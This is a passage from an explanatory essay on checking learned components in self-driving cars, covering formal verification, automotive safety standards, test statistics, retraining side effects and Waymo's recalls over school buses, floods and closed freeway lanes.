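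Engineers can also inspect a network, but what they learn is usually less general. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, distinguish explanations of a whole model from explanations of a single answer. The maps that Wu and colleagues made of false bird reports explain single answers. They can show that branches contributed to one answer, but not what the network will do with the next photograph. A readable explanation of the whole model would be more useful. Salay and Czarnecki point out that people could spot bad logic in it even without a specification, because everyone is an expert at recognising pedestrians.

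Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody has tested. This is easy for the small detector. Its first widest-gap rule reports a pedestrian if ratio + 1.2 × speed exceeds 2.42. If an object's ratio is between 2.2 and 3.0 and its speed is between 0.5 and 2.0 metres per second, the total is at least 2.2 + 1.2 × 0.5, or 2.8. The detector therefore reports a pedestrian for all of the infinitely many combinations of ratio and speed in those ranges.

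Proofs about neural networks are harder because many networks consist largely of units that output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. Suppose *x* lies between −1 and 1, one unit receives *x*, another receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. The sum can't exceed 1, because at least one unit always outputs zero. A quick calculation that considers each unit separately gives a limit of only 2, because each output can be as high as 1. To prove the lower limit, a verification program has to treat positive and negative *x* as separate cases. Every further unit can double the number of cases, so 300 units could require 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits.

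In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) found a way to skip most of these cases and applied it to networks with 300 such units from an experimental system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses among five pieces of advice, such as a strong right turn. Because these inputs have a plain physical meaning, the researchers could state in numbers what it means for another aircraft to be close and approaching from the left, and then prove that the network gives the intended advice throughout that range. For some other properties, they found inputs for which the network gave the wrong advice.

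Newer verification programs can handle networks with millions of parameters, but for images they mostly prove that small changes to one particular picture don't alter the answer. Suppose a detector finds a dog in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels, and a program proves that it would still find the dog if each of the 921,600 numbers in the file changed by at most 2. The number of images this proof covers has more than 644,000 digits, but they would all look the same to a person. The proof does not cover the next frame, in which the dog has taken a step.

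Nobody can prove in this way that a detector finds every dog. The proof would need a definition, in pixel values, of the set of all images that contain a dog, and anyone who could write that definition would already have a perfect dog detector. Conventional software has the same limitation. A programmer can prove that the geometric rule reports every square of road whose readings differ in height by more than 0.15 metres, but not that every dog will produce such readings.

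Engineers can instead prove properties of the code around the network. Salay and colleagues suggest a "safety envelope", a set of behaviours known to be safe from which the learned component may choose. For example, ordinary code could stop the car from going faster than it can brake within the distance its sensors report as clear. If that distance is 40 metres, and the car reacts in half a second and slows by 7 metres per second every second, the limit is about 73 kilometres an hour. A programmer can prove that the car stays within this limit whatever speed the network outputs. But the proof assumes that the 40 metres are clear, so a car within the limit can still hit a dog 20 metres ahead if the sensors have missed it.

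### What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, regulates how people develop software but does not set a maximum error rate for it. It works on the principle that sufficiently rigorous development will reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Each function receives a grade from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), which determines how strongly the standard recommends each development technique.

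In a 2017 analysis, Salay and colleagues reviewed the standard's 75 software techniques, 34 of which apply to single units of software and the rest to how units fit together. They assumed that engineers would use learned models only as units, connected by ordinary code, and checked whether each of the 34 techniques could still be used.

About 40 percent of the 34 techniques did not apply to learned units at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for example, has no counterpart in a network. Some others needed adapting. In a walk-through, for instance, colleagues go through a program step by step, which they can't usefully do with millions of weights. The remaining techniques carried over unchanged, mostly because they treat the unit as a closed box. These include testing at the limits of the permitted input and deliberately introducing faults, which in a network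 can mean breaking connections or changing weights at random.

The 40 percent does not measure how much less safe a learned unit is, because some of the lost rules don't matter for a network. A rule about variable names, for example, is no loss where there are no variable names. Salay and colleagues propose that the standard state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. It is more worrying that most of the highly recommended techniques that still applied directly were for the lower-risk grades, since braking for pedestrians is unlikely to be in one of those grades.

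In the follow-up, Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods, apparently because they add eight coding guidelines. They assess how many verification and testing methods remain usable if engineers lack a specification, or if engineers can't interpret the finished component. Verification here includes design review, design analysis and formal proof. They give more weight in the percentages to methods that the standard recommends more strongly.

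| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people can't interpret the component | 26% | 97% |

A learned dog detector has both problems, since nobody can fully specify what a dog looks like. At most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods therefore remain usable for it.

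Salay and colleagues also advised that the standard should not encourage end-to-end learning. Safety assessors rely on dividing a system into parts they can understand and check one at a time. Even if assessors identified parts with distinct functions inside an end-to-end network, retraining it on slightly different data could rearrange them. In some cases, such a network also needs exponentially more training examples than a system with a programmed structure. Tesla and others have since moved towards end-to-end systems. The advice was mainly about whether outsiders can assess such a system, and one that is hard to assess may still drive well.

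One recommendation for parts that have to be learned is to plan for failure, for example by using two pedestrian detectors with different models and different training data. If the detectors disagree, at least one is wrong, and the car can slow down. Suppose each misses 10 percent of pedestrians. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person 1 percent of the time. If 60 percent of the people missed by one were also missed by the other, the figure would be 6 percent. The Ariane computers lacked this protection because they ran identical software.

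ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, but a detector that has learned to treat dogs as background isn't obviously malfunctioning when it ignores one. ISO 21448, "Safety of the intended functionality", published in full in 2022, covers harm caused by the limits of sensors and algorithms when nothing is broken, as well as misuse that designers could have foreseen. Under this standard, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. Testing should reveal unknown hazards, and design changes should then reduce them. Salay and Czarnecki, writing while the standard was still in draft, noted that it covered hazards and tests of the whole vehicle but set no requirements for developing the software.

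ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, fills part of that gap. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), a provisional document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Developers who follow it must set safety requirements for each learned component, specify and check its data, and monitor it once it is on the road. They must also argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Data sets therefore receive some of the scrutiny that code receives under ISO 26262. This should help with a detector whose training images contain no dogs, provided that the developers include dogs in the data requirements.

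### How many dogs are enough?

Suppose a car meets 300 dogs in independent encounters and detects them all. If its true miss rate is *p*, the probability of this result is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

If the car missed 2 percent of dogs, it would detect all 300 only 0.2 percent of the time, so a rate that high is hard to believe. If it missed 1 percent, it would detect them all 4.9 percent of the time. Engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the car misses no more than about 1 percent of dogs, but detecting all 300 does not rule out a miss rate of one in 150.

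More generally, *n* encounters without a miss put an upper limit of about 3/*n* on the miss rate. For 300 encounters the limit is about 1 percent, much tighter than the margin of 7.8 percentage points from Hoeffding's inequality, because the inequality covers any result and this calculation uses the fact that there were no misses. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent, and the engineers would need about 474 encounters with only one miss to get it back to 1 percent.

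Testers would need about 30,000 encounters without a miss to show that a car misses at most one dog in 10,000. If a car meets a dog in its lane once every 1,000 miles (an invented figure), that takes 30 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would need 100 days. Strictly, the count starts again whenever the software changes. Waymo released software on 20 August and 5 November 2025, only 77 days apart, according to its filings on its school-bus recall, and there may have been other releases in between.

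Engineers can shorten this by running new software on recordings of old encounters. But recordings they have already used to find and fix faults are no longer an independent test. As with any test set, the encounters must also be independent of one another and resemble those the car will have later.

Reading code can make some of this testing unnecessary. If a hand-written rule only compares height with 1.0 metre, engineers can check it with objects of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 metres, because they can see in the code that nothing else affects the result. They can test a network at similar heights, but they don't know where its own thresholds lie. This advantage applies only to the rule. Engineers still have to test whether the laser scanner gives the right height for a wet black dog, so a car with hand-written software needs those 300 dogs too.

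### Repairing a rule and retraining a model

If an engineer lowers the minimum height in the hand-written detector from 1.0 to 0.7 metres, objects between those heights that pass the width and speed tests will now count as pedestrians. No other answers will change. The engineer can predict this before making the repair, and can also see that it may be a bad one because some of these objects will be litter bins.

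Retraining the small detector has less obvious effects. After the engineer added one unlabelled running dog to its training set, its rule was ratio + 0.2 × speed greater than 1.82. It missed a crossing wheelchair user with a ratio of 1.4 and a speed of 1.1, who scored only 1.62. To repair this, the engineer adds that person to the training set with the label "pedestrian". The wheelchair user is now the lowest-scoring person in the set, and the highest-scoring background examples still score 1.20. Training leaves the widest gap on each side of the limit by placing it halfway between these two scores, at 1.41.

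The detector now finds the wheelchair user. It also reports a litter bin with a ratio of 1.5, which the previous version correctly ignored, even though the engineer did not change the examples of bins. Engineers can work out everything that has changed in a detector that uses two measurements, but they have to test for such changes in one with millions of parameters. Wu and colleagues' extra training on horse photographs had a similar side effect on a larger scale.

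Side effects can also occur when the new model scores as well as the old one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed why in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on the same photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy on pixelated ones varied more than ten times as much. The three rules that fitted the same six examples were a small case of this problem.

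An ordinary test score is therefore a poor check on a repair. If engineers add dogs to the training data and retrain, the new detector may match the old one on the usual photographs but do worse in fog, and they would notice only if they tested it in fog. The 50 copies don't show how large the difference would be for a driving system, which gets far more varied data and testing than an image classifier in a laboratory.

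A new model can score better than the old one on a test and still make mistakes that the old one did not. Suppose the old model is right about 9,000 of 10,000 images and the new one is right about 9,200. The new model may have corrected 200 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 500 and made 300 new ones. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call the new mistakes "negative flips". They reduced them by penalising the new model for departing from the old one where the old one had been right. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, also found negative flips between successive versions of language models. According to Salay and colleagues, the instability of training also makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment.

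### Waymo and the school buses

In American states such as Texas, drivers must wait when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars slowed or stopped for such buses and then set off again too early. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with NHTSA, the road safety regulator.

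The software already had features to keep cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking a priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The older features had not caused this before. A change in one part of the program had made another part behave harmfully, much as the new flight path did with the old Ariane routine.

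We cannot tell from the public record whether the fault lay in a learned part, a hand-written part or the connection between them. Companies usually train the models that predict other road users, and "don't block a school bus" sounds like a written rule, but Waymo does not say in the NHTSA filing which parts were learned, and the field for the cause is blank.

The first known case occurred on 22 September. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the regulator opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo decided on an urgent update on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update gave waiting for the bus priority over keeping out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It updated the fleet within eight weeks of the first known case, which is quick, and no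 owner had to take a car to a garage.

The violations continued after the update. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a recording from 19 December in which a Waymo car slowed but did not fully stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus. By then, cameras on Austin's school buses had recorded at least 22 violations that school year, some of them before the update. Waymo said its performance had materially improved.

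A case from 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

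The November update may have worked as intended, since giving the bus priority doesn't help if a person has told the car that the bus's signals are off. The software may not have recognised the signals with enough confidence, or a rule may have required a human check in such situations. Either way, the human check that should have made up for the software's uncertainty produced the wrong answer. The NTSB had not determined the probable cause.

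In November 2026, the regulator began examining whether the update was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* says that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing it. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the regulator also wants to identify what caused the later incidents.

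Most of the incidents came after the update, but it may still have reduced how often they happened. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, while the later period lasted about a year. In a hypothetical case with 10 incidents in the first two months and 15 in the next twelve, 60 percent would come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to 1.25. Waymo also said it had received no citations since March 2026. This is some evidence of improvement, although part of that time was the summer holiday and a citation requires somebody to report the car. The update clearly did not end the problem, since incidents continued after it.

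### Floods and closed freeway lanes

A company can also respond to a fault by keeping its cars away from the situation. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. The software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that Waymo changed its maps and weather restrictions the same day to exclude more roads at risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy. Because the software had detected the water, labelling more pictures of floods would not obviously have helped. The restrictions did not fully solve the problem either. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone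 incidents*.

The cars' handling of closed freeway lanes was harder to repair. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction.

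Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failed recognition suggests a learned detector with too few examples of such zones, whereas a wrong priority might come from a written rule, a badly chosen number or a trained planner. Waymo does not say how many events had each cause or which parts of the software were learned, and the cause field is blank in this report too.

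The remedy addressed both possibilities. Waymo improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. It also improved how it identified planned closures beforehand and allowed remote staff to help more if a car entered one. All the affected cars had the new software by 29 June. According to the NHTSA filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, while SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo announced the return of its freeway service on 30 July, starting in Phoenix.

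On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. California's motor vehicle department barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the incidents had happened despite corrective measures taken after May, CBS News reports.

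The same kind of event therefore recurred about four months after the whole fleet received the repair. Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly before and after the June update, so the recurrence doesn't prove that the update was useless. It is also unclear whether the old fault survived or a new one produced the same result. But the regulator had to judge the repair by what the cars did, and three cars in one closed zone suggest a shared weakness more than an isolated error. All three presumably ran the same software, so, like the two Ariane computers, they were likely to make the same mistake in the same place.

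On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports. One followed a collision at a junction, where a car had obeyed a police officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already updated the software to address this problem on 6 November. The other recall again concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had by then taken its cars off freeways nationwide and was still working on the remedy.
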